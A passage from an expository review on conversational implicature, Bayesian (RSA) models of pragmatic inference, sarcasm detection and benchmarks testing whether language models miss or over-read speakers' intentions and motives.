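Suppose the priors are equal and the listener thinks there is an even chance that Laura has checked every letter. If all the letters have cheques, she now says "some" with probability ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 1 = 2/3, and the probability of "not all" falls from 0.75 to 0.6. If the listener is sure that she hasn't checked them all, it falls to 0.5, the prior. Similarly, Lee's reply would be weaker evidence of reservations if Dana thought Lee had arrived late.

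Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested this with 50 people. Participants read that letters to Laura's company almost always contain cheques, and that Laura had looked at one, two or all three of the day's letters and said "some" had cheques. They then divided $100 in bets among the possible numbers of cheques. When Laura had looked at all three letters, participants bet much less on three cheques than on two. When she had looked at only one or two, that difference disappeared. This analysis left out trials in which participants did not clearly accept what the story implied about her knowledge, for instance because they thought she might know what was in the unopened letters.

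A second experiment used number words. When Laura had looked at two of the three letters and said that one had a cheque, participants bet more on one cheque than on three. They did not bet more on one than on two, because they allowed for a cheque in the letter she hadn't opened.

### Wrong inputs to valid reasoning

Bayes' rule guarantees only that a conclusion follows from its inputs. A listener can calculate correctly and still invent an intention by starting from a wrong prior, comparing the remark with alternatives the speaker never considered, or assuming the speaker chose words more deliberately than they did.

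The probability of an intention also depends on the prior. If one colleague in twenty is jealous of Dana, and a jealous colleague is three times as likely as any other to praise only the slides, Lee's reply raises the probability of jealousy from 5% to about 14%. If Dana wrongly believes that half of all colleagues are jealous, the same calculation gives 75%. A language model trained on too few null items could acquire a similar fault, assigning too high a prior probability to hidden meanings even if it weighed the words correctly.

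The inference depends just as much on which alternatives Dana compares with Lee's reply. In context B, Dana asked only whether the slides were readable, so Lee was choosing between replies such as "They were very clear" and "They were hard to read." If Dana instead compares his reply with "The whole talk was excellent," the formulas again give a probability of 0.75 that Lee has reservations, although he would have said the same thing with or without them. Goodman and Frank describe a version of the model that prevents this error by assuming that the speaker aims to convey only information about the current topic. Training on contrasts with alternative utterances likewise depends on choosing alternatives the speaker might really have used.

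Some speakers may not think of an alternative even when it is relevant. Goodman and Frank report an experiment in which most five-year-olds accepted "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three horses had jumped. One explanation is that young children don't yet connect "some" with "all." The evidence for this is that even three-year-olds can draw implicatures in games where the alternatives are simple objects in front of them. If so, an adult who takes such a child's "some" to mean "not all" is relying on a contrast the child didn't have in mind.

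The parameter α measures how deliberately the speaker chooses words. In the example with equal priors, raising α from 1 to 4 increases the probability of "not all" from 0.75 to 0.94. If Laura had picked at random between the true options, the probability would be 0.67. A listener who overestimates α therefore reads too much into a careless choice of words. Goodman and Frank acknowledge that speakers make mistakes, work under time pressure and sometimes neglect the listener's point of view. Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus (2016) note in *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences* that speakers also often give more or less information than a rational-speaker model predicts.

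A listener doesn't have to fix α in advance. Goodman and Frank describe an extension in which the listener simultaneously works out what kind of speaker this is and what they mean. *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, by He and Kaiser, explores a version in which an odd remark can lead the listener to think the speaker is less rational, instead of looking for a clever reason behind the remark.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a message

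*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies what happens when a simulated robot misjudges how deliberately a person is conveying a goal. The robot watches the person act and infers what they want. In one example, it sees someone walk on the pavement and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed.

A "literal" person takes a good route, and uses grass or pavement equally often if both are allowed. A "pedagogic" person wants to teach the robot, so always walks on the grass if it is allowed. Suppose the robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it is certain. If the person was only out for a walk, the robot that assumed a pedagogic person has inferred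 a message the person didn't intend.

Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is at least as costly as the opposite one, in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. The proof compares four pairs:

1. A pedagogic robot does at least as well with a pedagogic person as a literal robot does, because it is by definition the best partner for that person.
2. With a literal robot, a pedagogic person does at least as well as a literal person, because the pedagogic person has adapted to that robot.
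3. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as a pedagogic robot, because it is by definition the best partner for that person.

A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The pair in which both are pedagogic ranks highest, so the proof does not show that literal interpretation is better in general.

The next test used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. These participants were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly. The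 robots had to infer from each route which colours were safe.

The result agreed with the proof. The pedagogic robot with literal people was significantly less accurate than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach. More surprisingly, the pedagogic robot was no more accurate than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach. Its accuracy was slightly lower, but not significantly.

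Part of the explanation is that people vary. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the literal participants, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Even with that drop, the pedagogic robot would have been more accurate than the literal one, so real people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

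The pedagogic robot did no better with a model that predicted people's moves more accurately. Milli and Dragan proved that a better model of people's behaviour can be worse at inferring their goals. In their example, the better model matches how often people take each action, but gives two goals equal probability after one ambiguous action. The worse model gets the frequencies wrong but gives the right goal a higher probability. A developer therefore can't assume that a model which is good at predicting what people will say is also good at inferring what they want.

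The participants moved through a grid instead of talking, so the experiment applies to conversation only by analogy. The proof applies directly if speaker and listener want the same outcome, which may not be true when the speaker is hiding a motive. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a partner whose omissions were sometimes mistakes rather than hints.

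### Are the inputs chosen to fit the results?

Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, objected that the success of models like RSA can depend on choices made after the fact. One of their targets was Frank and Goodman's original experiment, in which people saw three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker referring to the blue circle can say "blue," which fits two of the objects, or "circle," which fits one. With α at 1, the model predicts that the speaker will say "circle" two-thirds of the time. Under standard decision theory, the speaker would always choose the better word, but Marcus and Davis showed that this rule fits the listeners' answers far worse than the model with α at 1.

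Marcus and Davis also criticized how Frank and Goodman collected the speakers' answers. Participants had to divide $100 between the words, which may have encouraged them to split their bets. They put about 67% on "circle," but Marcus and Davis suspected that everyone would have said "circle" if asked which word they would use.

The objection is weaker against the prior, which Frank and Goodman measured separately. They told one group of participants that a speaker had used an unknown word, and asked which object the speaker probably meant. This group's bets did not correlate significantly (r = 0.19) with those of the listeners, who heard a real word. When Frank and Goodman combined the measured prior with the model's predictions about speakers, the correlation with the listeners' bets was 0.99. It was still 0.87 without the easy cases, in which the model predicted a bet of 0 or 100.

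In their main comparison, Goodman and Stuhlmüller chose the prior that best fitted the results, which gave a correlation of 0.96. They then repeated the analysis with the expectations each participant had reported before hearing Laura's statement, and included the trials they had earlier left out. The correlation was 0.95, so the fit did not depend on choosing a prior to match the results, although they still adjusted α and one other setting to the data.

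Measuring people's prior beliefs can also show where the model fails. Degen and colleagues asked 60 people questions such as how many of 15 marbles would sink in a pool. Another 240 people read a witness's report, such as "Some of the marbles sank," and judged how many had sunk. The basic model predicts that people who are nearly certain beforehand that all the marbles will sink go on believing it after reading the report. But readers still largely inferred "not all," and the prior had only a small effect.

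Degen and colleagues suggested that listeners who hear an odd remark start to doubt their own assumptions. They may wonder, for example, whether the marbles are hollow plastic. In the revised model, the listener can decide that the situation is unusual and give every outcome the same prior. In the letters example, if the listener starts with an even chance that something is unusual, the revision raises the probability of "not all" from 0.19 to about 0.50. It also cut the average squared error in the predicted number of objects from 14.53 to 2.15. Degen and colleagues had adjusted two settings to fit these answers, the practice Marcus and Davis criticized. But with the same settings, the revised model also predicted the pattern of answers when 60 more people judged whether the objects were normal.

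The basic model also makes a false prediction about priors, that under certain conditions people will use "Mary came" to convey that both Mary and Peter came. *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector, 2022) found no such effect, although priors did influence which message people chose. The best-fitting models had a separate built-in mechanism for reading "Mary came" as "only Mary came."

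Alternatives are harder to measure than priors. Laboratory experiments usually avoid the problem by limiting the speaker to a few words, and Goodman and Frank list how people arrive at alternatives as an open question. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) describes an attempt to have language models supply them. In its game, a speaker gives a clue to a number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as hot to cold, and a listener guesses the number. "Early winter," for example, was a clue for 70. Applying the RSA formulas significantly improved the models' clues, but not the accuracy of their guesses. In one case the formulas made a guess worse by reducing the model's confidence in extreme values, plausibly because the alternative clues it had generated also pointed to extreme values.

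## Sarcasm and concealed motives

Grice's account and the RSA model both start from the assumption that speakers choose words to help the hearer. Sarcastic speakers complicate this by saying something they don't believe, though they still expect the hearer to recognize their real attitude. A speaker with a concealed motive doesn't want the hearer to recognize it.

### How sarcasm works

Suppose Dana's projector failed, the audience saw only grey blurs, and Lee said afterwards, "The slides were very clear." Both know this is false. In Grice's terms, Lee has flouted the maxim of Quality, so Dana looks for another meaning, most obviously the opposite. If this were faint praise, Lee would mean the literal words and imply something more, but a sarcastic speaker doesn't mean the literal words, so a hearer who misses the sarcasm will believe the reverse of what Lee thinks.

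Dana can make this inference because both of them know about the projector. A colleague who missed the talk would have no reason to doubt the remark, unless Lee's voice or face gave it away. An email carries neither cue. In *Egocentrism over E-Mail* (2005), Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues had students send a partner sarcastic and serious statements, either in writing or as a voice recording. Senders in both groups expected their partner to identify the tone about 78% of the time. Listeners did so about three-quarters of the time, but readers managed only 56%, when guessing would give 50%. Kruger and colleagues attributed the overconfidence to egocentrism, the writers' difficulty in imagining how their words read to someone who doesn't already know the intended tone.

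### Who decides whether a remark was sarcastic?

Training or testing a sarcasm detector requires labeled examples. The labels can come from the author, an onlooker, or a marker such as the hashtag #sarcasm, and these sources often disagree.

Markers such as hashtags are the easiest source of sarcasm labels, because a program can collect millions of them. But a writer may use the hashtag to talk about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!", and many sarcastic writers don't use one. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) compared hashtags with the judgements of outside annotators, who had read an older collection of tweets with the hashtags removed. Of the 831 tweets that originally had a sarcasm hashtag, the annotators judged 486, or 58%, to be sincere. Some of the writers may have added the hashtag because their words alone didn't reveal the sarcasm.

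Reddit users can mark a comment as sarcastic by ending it with "/s". *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025) describes a collection of 533 million comments, 1.3 million of which have the marker. It reports that sarcastic comments without the marker make up about 2% of the data. If that holds for the whole collection, there are about eight unmarked sarcastic comments for every marked one.

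Oprea and Magdy built what they believe was the first sarcasm dataset labeled by the people who wrote the tweets. They asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three sincere tweets they had already posted. Users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrite it to convey the same message without sarcasm. A linguist then discarded tweets with unclear explanations. The final dataset has 777 sarcastic and 3,707 sincere tweets. None contains the kind of hashtag that earlier researchers had relied on.

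Three onlookers then judged each tweet in a test set, and Oprea and Magdy took the majority view.

| | Onlookers judged it sarcastic | Onlookers judged it sincere |
|---|---|---|
| **Author meant it sarcastically** | 61 | 26 |
| **Author meant it sincerely** | 50 | 322 |

Oprea and Magdy distinguish *intended* sarcasm, which depends on the author's view, from *perceived* sarcasm, which depends on the audience's. Onlookers who labeled tweets caught 70% of the intended sarcasm and wrongly flagged 13% of the sincere tweets. Because sincere tweets were far more common, these errors made up 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic. Oprea and Magdy conclude that researchers shouldn't trust onlookers' labels as a record of what authors meant.

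A reader may have good reason to label a tweet differently from its author. In one tweet, the author thanked a writer for being entertaining at a book signing and added, "You did not disappoint!" The author explained that the writer had berated them there for supposedly lying about a flight. A stranger could not know this, and the tweet also makes sense as sincere thanks. In Saul's terms, the author's label records what the speaker tried to convey, and the onlooker's label records what the audience understood. Neither label settles whether the words and context made the intended meaning available. A model that reads the tweet as sincere has missed the author's intent but has drawn a reasonable conclusion from the evidence.

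Some of the disagreement is also about what "sarcasm" means. The linguist classed only 324 of the 777 tweets as sarcasm in the narrow sense of a false statement that criticizes someone. The rest included 64 overstatements, such as a complaint that the worst part of giving up cigarettes is meeting old schoolmates at a vape shop. An onlooker could understand that tweet and still not call it sarcastic.

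### Why most sarcasm labels can be wrong

Most messages are sincere, so even a good sarcasm detector can flag more sincere messages than sarcastic ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are sarcastic, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of each kind. It would flag 45 sarcastic messages and 95 sincere ones.

1. There are 50 sarcastic messages. The detector catches 45 and misses 5.
2. There are 950 sincere messages. The detector correctly accepts 855 and wrongly flags 95.
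3. It has therefore called 140 messages sarcastic, and is right about 45 of them, or **32%**.

By Bayes' rule, most of the messages the detector flags are sincere, because a sarcastic message is nine times as likely as a sincere one to be flagged, but sincere messages are nineteen times as common. The detector classifies 900 of the 1,000 messages correctly. A program that called every message sincere would classify 950 correctly but would catch no sarcasm.

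Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few sarcastic messages. If the detector caught all 50 but still flagged 95 sincere ones, 34% of its sarcasm labels would be right. If it still caught 45 but flagged only 19 sincere ones (2%), 70% would be right.

Many researchers test sarcasm detectors on sets in which half the messages are sarcastic. A detector whose sarcasm labels are right 90% of the time on such a set would be right less often on messages where sarcasm is rarer, and the test doesn't show this.

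### Language models as sarcasm detectors

Gole and Miranskyy asked models whether Reddit comments about politics were sarcastic, without first training them on the task. Half of the comments were sarcastic. The best model without this training, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was right 70% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.75. F1 combines the share of sarcastic comments that a model catches with the share of its sarcasm labels that are right. Together, the accuracy and F1 score imply that GPT-4 caught about 90% of the sarcastic comments and wrongly flagged about half of the sincere ones.

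Llama-2-13b-chat scored 0.51 for accuracy and 0.67 for F1, which means it called almost every comment sarcastic. A model can get an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set by labelling every comment sarcastic. After training on thousands of labelled comments, half of them sincere, the related model Llama-2-13b scored 0.83 on both measures. It caught about 83% of the sarcastic comments and wrongly flagged about 16% of the sincere ones. Human readers averaged 83% accuracy on the same kind of comment.

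The table applies these rates to the 1,000 messages above. Its figures are only a rough guide, because a detector may not perform equally well on a different mix of messages.

| Detector | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Share of sarcasm labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on each class | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Onlookers in Oprea and Magdy's test | 35 | 128 | 22% |
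| GPT-4 without training on the task | 45 | 475 | 9% |
| Llama-2-13b after training | 41 | 151 | 22% |

Instructions can also shift a model towards one kind of error. In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort lines from television dialogue into seven types of sarcasm or "not sarcasm." With one prompt, the model reasoned step by step. With another, it first named the emotions of the situation and the line, then looked for a mismatch. The second prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on deadpan sarcasm from 33% to 50% and on raging sarcasm from 25% to 42%. But its accuracy on sincere lines fell from 91% to 66%, while people scored 95%. Among 950 sincere messages, the model would label about 320 as sarcastic instead of 84.

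One line that every model got wrong comes from a scene in which Raj catches his friend Howard in a lie. Raj asks whether the walk Howard just described went down "Liars' Lane," then calls him a big liar. The models labelled this obnoxious sarcasm. Raj is teasing, but he means the accusation literally. Gao and colleagues suggest that the models reacted to the exaggeration and harsh wording and missed the playful tone.

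Sound and pictures supply some of the cues missing from text, but they don't remove the problem. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) reports that adding sound helped models find sarcasm they had missed in a transcript, but could also make them mistake sincere lines for sarcasm. *ProSarc* (2026) describes a check on the 50 clips about which a speech-based detector was least certain. Two people who only heard the clips agreed on 68% of them. Both judged 12 of the clips sincere, while a third person, who watched the video, judged those 12 sarcastic. The researchers took them as sarcasm that only the picture reveals. However, the viewer was asked to mark where the sarcasm started, peaked and ended, and found some in all 50 clips. The task itself may have encouraged the viewer to see sarcasm.

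Researchers can detect over-reading by pairing each sarcastic remark with a sincere use of it. *(RSA)^2* (2025) describes a set of 50 ironic scenarios, each with a rewritten version in which the speaker means the remark literally. A model that interprets every remark as ironic gets only half of the set right.

### Why the tests for implicature don't reveal motives

A sarcastic speaker has a communicated intention, which succeeds only if the hearer recognizes it. If Dana doesn't realize that Lee is mocking the slides, the joke fails. A motive, however, can influence what someone says whether or not the hearer notices it. If jealousy influences Lee's reply, Lee probably hopes that Dana won't notice.

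Grice's definition of implicature doesn't cover concealed motives. It requires the speaker to expect the hearer to work out the implicature, but a person hiding jealousy expects the hearer not to notice it. Calculability and cancellation can't identify concealed motives either, because they apply only to what a speaker conveys.

The RSA model has the same problem. Its speaker chooses words that make the truth easier to guess, but people who conceal a motive try to make that motive harder to guess, often by saying what someone with a better motive would say.

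### What can support a claim about a motive

Evidence about motives mostly comes from outside the message. Dana could look at how Lee behaves over time, what Lee stands to gain, and whether Lee tells different people different things.

Observing conduct over time helps because weak evidence can accumulate. In the earlier example, a reply three times as likely from a jealous colleague raised the probability of jealousy from 5% to about 14%. A second, equally strong piece of evidence would raise it to 32%, and a third to 59%. This calculation assumes the incidents are independent. If Lee praises only the slides after everyone's talks, the three replies reflect a habit, and Dana has learned almost nothing about whether Lee is jealous.

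A person's interests affect how likely a motive is to begin with. If Lee and Dana have applied for the same promotion, rivalry is a more plausible motive than it would be between strangers. But people often act for reasons other than self-interest, so an interest alone shows only that Lee had a possible motive.

Inconsistency can show that someone is concealing something. If Lee tells Dana that Dana's argument was excellent but tells their manager that it was weak, Lee has misled at least one of them. Dana can't tell why from the inconsistency alone, because Lee could have said both things to spare Dana's feelings or to damage Dana's chances of promotion.

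*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models understand white lies, such as claiming to have a reservation tonight in order to turn down an invitation politely. In its 100 conversations, characters leave and rejoin, so the liar can tell one person the real reason while another hears only the excuse. A model that reads the whole conversation can compare the two accounts. Nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did substantially worse than people. They could often keep track of what each character knew but failed to use it to explain why the speaker had lied. Since the conversations are built around white lies, the test can't measure how often a model would suspect an honest speaker of telling one.

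An assistant that receives a single message from a stranger usually has no earlier behaviour to compare it with, and no information about what the person stands to gain or has told anyone else. Some models still respond with suspicion. A message such as "I want to get back at my brother" is different because it states the motive.

### Malice and virtue in a whistleblower

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, examined what models infer when a story leaves the motive open. In one scenario, Stephan, who works in insurance, finds out that his colleagues have been misleading customers. In different versions of the story he says nothing, raises the problem inside the company, or goes to the regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier experiment, 201 people wrote why they thought he acted as he did. Depending on what Stephan did, 8.5–16.3% of them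 mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4 12B, an openly available model, complete the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version. It named such a wish in at most 1% of its answers.

When Wu and Shi then added one sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, the share of answers that named a wish to harm rose to 55–93%. An irrelevant sentence about Stephan moving an armchair left it at 0–7%. The model could evidently attribute malice, but rarely did so without being given a reason.

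The difference between the model's answers and people's doesn't show that the model missed anything. Stephan is fictional and the original story doesn't state his motive, so nobody can check whether the people who suspected malice were right. Leaving malice out is defensible on the evidence in the story. The answers to the version with the grudge are harder to judge, because a grudge makes malice more likely but someone with a grudge can still report misconduct out of duty. The prompt also left little room to say that the motive was unclear, and no people read that version for comparison.

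The model attributed good motives more often than people did. When Stephan reported the problem within the company, 87% of its answers mentioned concern for others, compared with 49% of people's. Wu and Shi studied this further using a similar story about a physician who discovers a colleague's fraudulent billing. They trained probes, simple programs that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents something, and compared the probes' estimates with the model's own ratings of the physician's motives.

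For self-interest and intent to harm, the model's ratings did not differ significantly from the internal estimates when the physician reported the fraud to the clinic or the authorities. Wu and Shi therefore found no sign that the model internally represented malice that its ratings left out. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were well above the internal estimates. The model even rated duty higher in this story, which doesn't state a motive, than in short texts where duty was the stated motive. A probe can miss information that the model stores in another form, so these results are evidence only about the particular signals Wu and Shi measured.

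Four Claude models also rated the physician who reported the fraud as less self-interested and less intent on harm than people did, though Wu and Shi couldn't inspect the models' internal activity. Crediting someone with an unsupported good motive is less likely to hurt them than accusing them of malice, but it is still inventing intent, and it could mislead a user who asks an assistant whether to trust a colleague.

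### How psychologists measure over-reading

People with hostile attribution bias make the opposite mistake. They tend to interpret ambiguous behaviour as deliberately hostile, for example by assuming that someone who bumped into them in a corridor did it on purpose. *Hostile attributional bias and aggressive behavior in global context* (Dodge et al., 2015) studied 1,299 children in nine countries. Each child imagined ten ambiguous provocations, said whether the other child had meant harm, and predicted their own response. In every group, children were more likely to say they would retaliate in the situations where they had assumed hostile intent.

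No single answer from the children was wrong, since the stories didn't say what the other child intended. The bias shows up only as a pattern across many stories or in comparison with other people. A tester could look for the same pattern in language models, some of which read ill will into innocent questions. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) describes a different use of models, which were trained to score people's answers to a questionnaire about hostile attribution.

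The Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition does have correct answers. It tests mentalizing, the ability to infer what other people think, feel and intend. The person taking the test watches a 15-minute film about four people who meet for dinner. The film stops 45 times for a question about a character's thoughts, feelings or intentions. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones:

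- an **excessive** answer, which reads too much into the character's behaviour;
- a **reduced** answer, which recognizes that the character has thoughts or feelings but infers too little;
- an answer with **no mentalizing**, which, as *Cognitive Correlates of Different Mentalizing Abilities* explains, attributes the behaviour to objective circumstances instead of a state of mind.

In *Theory of mind in women with borderline personality disorder or schizophrenia*, Vaskinn, Antonsen and colleagues (2015) gave the test to three groups of 25 women. Borderline personality disorder involves unstable emotions and relationships. The table gives the average number of answers of each type.

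| Group | Correct | Excessive | Reduced | No mentalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy women | 36.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Women with borderline personality disorder | 34.7 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Women with schizophrenia | 29.2 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 3.7 |

The total scores of the women with borderline personality disorder and the healthy women did not differ significantly, but the women with borderline personality disorder gave more excessive answers and slightly fewer reduced ones. A test that recorded only right and wrong answers would have missed this. The women with schizophrenia made more errors of every type. The groups were small, but the difference in their patterns of errors was statistically significant.

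Unlike null items, excessive answers show when a viewer reads too much into film characters who do have thoughts and feelings to infer. For Lee's reply in context A, the jealousy reading would be an excessive answer, "Lee has reservations" would be correct, and "Lee liked the slides" would be reduced.

### Clinical tests and error types for language models

In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several tests from autism research. One, the Faux Pas Test, has ten stories in which somebody says something awkward by accident and ten in which nobody does. In one story, Sarah spills coffee on a dress and tells Helen she had planned to wear it to Helen's party, forgetting that the party is a surprise. To answer well, a model has to notice the blunder without concluding that Sarah meant to spoil the surprise.

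GPT-4 came close to human accuracy. However, the main score, out of 60, covers only the ten stories with a blunder, so a model could earn full marks while also reporting blunders in the ten stories without one. The tests date from November 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

Across the tests, GPT-4 used expressions such as "maybe" in up to 42% of its answers. Holl-Etten and colleagues consider this a drawback for an assistant that autistic people might use, because they benefit from clear answers. But hedging is appropriate when a story doesn't settle what a character was thinking, so a tester can't tell whether the model was too cautious by counting hedges, and would also need to know how often the hedged answers were right.

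*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) separates the mental states that models miss in real conversations from those they invent. It uses six recorded dialogues in which one person searches a building while another directs the search remotely. Three language models read the transcripts and, after every remark, noted what each person believed, wanted and had agreed to do. Human annotators, who also had video, made the same kind of notes, which Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used as the standard.

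An omission is a belief or goal that the annotators recorded but the model did not. An unsupported belief is a belief or goal that the model adds and the annotators' notes neither confirm nor contradict. For example, a model might write that the searcher now wants to follow the director's instructions, at a point where the annotators recorded no new goal. This goal is plausible, but nothing that happened at that point supports it. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz consider unsupported beliefs more serious than omissions because a teammate who acts on one could be misled, though they note that missing a critical update can also harm the team.

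## What implicature benchmarks measure

Researchers usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, to test whether language models understand implicature. The score is normally the share of questions a model answers correctly. A model can lose points by missing what the speaker meant or by inventing something the speaker didn't mean, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these errors. Whether a benchmark can distinguish them depends on which wrong answers it offers and whether it includes speakers who mean only what they say.

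### Two early benchmarks

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 short exchanges in which a reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther invites Juan to her party on Friday, and he replies, "I have to work." The model sees the exchange once with the ending "which means no" and once with "which means yes." It is correct if it gives the right version the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. Models with no training beyond pretraining scored between 51% and 61%, and people averaged 86.2%. GPT-4, which had to answer yes or no directly, scored 81.8%. With five worked examples of step-by-step reasoning in its prompt, it scored 86.5%.

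Models persistently misread one exchange, in which someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it." The reply implies that there is a bus. Given five examples without reasoning, GPT-4 took it to mean "no" under all six wordings of the prompt. The model inferred an implied answer, but the wrong one, so the mistake fits neither category of error. Both answers in this test are implied meanings, and a model can't respond that the reply leaves the matter open. A score of 82% therefore doesn't show whether the model tends to read too little or too much into a remark.

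Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, offered a wider choice of answers. Their test has seven tasks, covering white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphor, humour, replies that flout Grice's maxims, and whether two sentences form a coherent story. In one item, as Nate gets ready to leave home, his wife points to a full garbage bag and asks, "Are you going out?" The options are:

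- She wants Nate to take the garbage out. (correct)
- She wants to know Nate's plans. (literal)
- She wants Nate to bring his friends over. (unsupported)
- She wants Nate to spend more time with the family. (unsupported)

A model that picks the literal option has missed the intent, and one that picks either of the last two has invented an intent. The strongest models of the time mostly chose correctly, and most of their mistakes were choices of the literal option. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 chose the literal option more often than people did. These results are good evidence that those models missed intent more often than they invented it, at least when the invented options were as far-fetched as these.

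Hu and colleagues also removed the stories and left only the remark and the question. For both models and people, accuracy fell most on irony and much less on indirect requests and metaphors. The drop on irony is desirable. In one story, a father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here," while his two children fight in the back seat. Without the story, a careful reader has no reason to suspect irony, takes the remark literally, and is marked wrong. A model that still chose the ironic answer would be over-reading, although the answer options might reveal the irony.

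Models have since caught up with people on some tests of this kind. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-4o outscored people on a pragmatic reasoning task when its prompt included an outline of pragmatic theory. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with engineers, PhD students and high-school students on 13 abilities, including pragmatic reasoning. The best models beat all three groups on nine of the abilities, but the median model did so on only one.

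*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. Its dataset, ImplicatureX, includes 144 exchanges adapted from earlier collections, among them Hu's test and the collection Ruis and colleagues used. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from March 2026, accepted the implied meaning in 81% of these exchanges, compared with 91% for people. The format differs from both original tests, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier scores.

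### One question in several contexts

*DRInQ* keeps a question fixed and changes the scene around it. In one scene, a timid guest asks the host, "Don't you feel cold?" Arai and Ren chose 30 everyday questions by hand and had GPT-4o expand them to 300. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a plain reading that needs no context, then scenes in which a speaker would use the same words for another purpose, such as scolding, offering or apologizing.

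The question "Have you done your homework?" can mean very different things depending on the context. A father who sternly asks his daughter while she is playing a video game means that she should stop and do her homework. A panicked student who asks her classmates means that she hasn't finished her own. A teaching assistant who asks after noticing that he posted the wrong assignment means that he didn't want the students to do it.

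Each test item gives one scene and five readings: the one GPT-4o wrote for that scene, the plain reading, and three written for other scenes. A model can't find the answer from the question alone, because every option is a reasonable interpretation of the question in some scene.

Arai and Ren then showed the items to 62 people and kept the 819 on which at least four of five annotators chose the same reading. They treated the annotators' choice as the correct answer, even where GPT-4o had intended another. For the main comparison, they selected 400 hard items, on which models tended to disagree with people or people had rejected GPT-4o's intended reading. The annotators' choice matched the intended reading on only 27% of the hard items, compared with 94% of the remaining items.

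People averaged 0.88 on the hard set. The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.67, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.65. GPT-5 scored 0.62, and the smallest model, GPT-5-nano, scored 0.45. Guessing would give 0.20. Some of the gap between models and people comes from how Arai and Ren selected the hard items. GPT-4o scored 0.62 on them but 0.82 on the full set.

Arai and Ren describe two recurring errors, one of which they call malintent attribution, or reading ill will into a remark. When the older sibling confidently offers to carry the shopping, the model that chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself" seems to have mistaken confidence for condescension. Annotators assumed that siblings help each other. In RSA terms, a kind sibling would be about as likely as a scornful one to speak confidently, so the confidence barely changes the probability of scorn.

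The other error is over-fixation on detail, in which a model infers too much from a detail that is actually in the scene. The model that interpreted the request for lower volume as an apology relied on the parent's sheepish expression, which annotators attributed to the awkwardness of asking. In both cases, the model identified a relevant fact but drew a stronger conclusion than the fact supports.

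Arai and Ren give examples of these errors but don't count them. With a score of 0.67, o3 got a third of the hard items wrong, but we can't tell from the score how often it over-read and how often it chose the plain reading when the speaker meant more.

They also tried instructions aimed at these errors. In one, the model was told to be charitable and not to assume malice without support. In another, it was told to draw an implication from a detail only if the detail was clearly relevant to the question. In a third, it was told to consider the plain question before the context. Such instructions raised GPT-5-nano's accuracy on the full set from 41% to as much as 73%, but made little or no difference to larger models. If the larger models' mistakes are also mostly over-readings, simply asking them to stop over-reading is not enough to correct those mistakes.

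### Recognizing an implicature and giving it up

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues built ImplicatureX to test whether a model can drop an implicature after the speaker cancels it. In their opening example, Bo offers to help, and Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks." Her reply implies that Bo could buy the drinks. Aya then cancels the implicature by adding that Cai must have got around to it by now.

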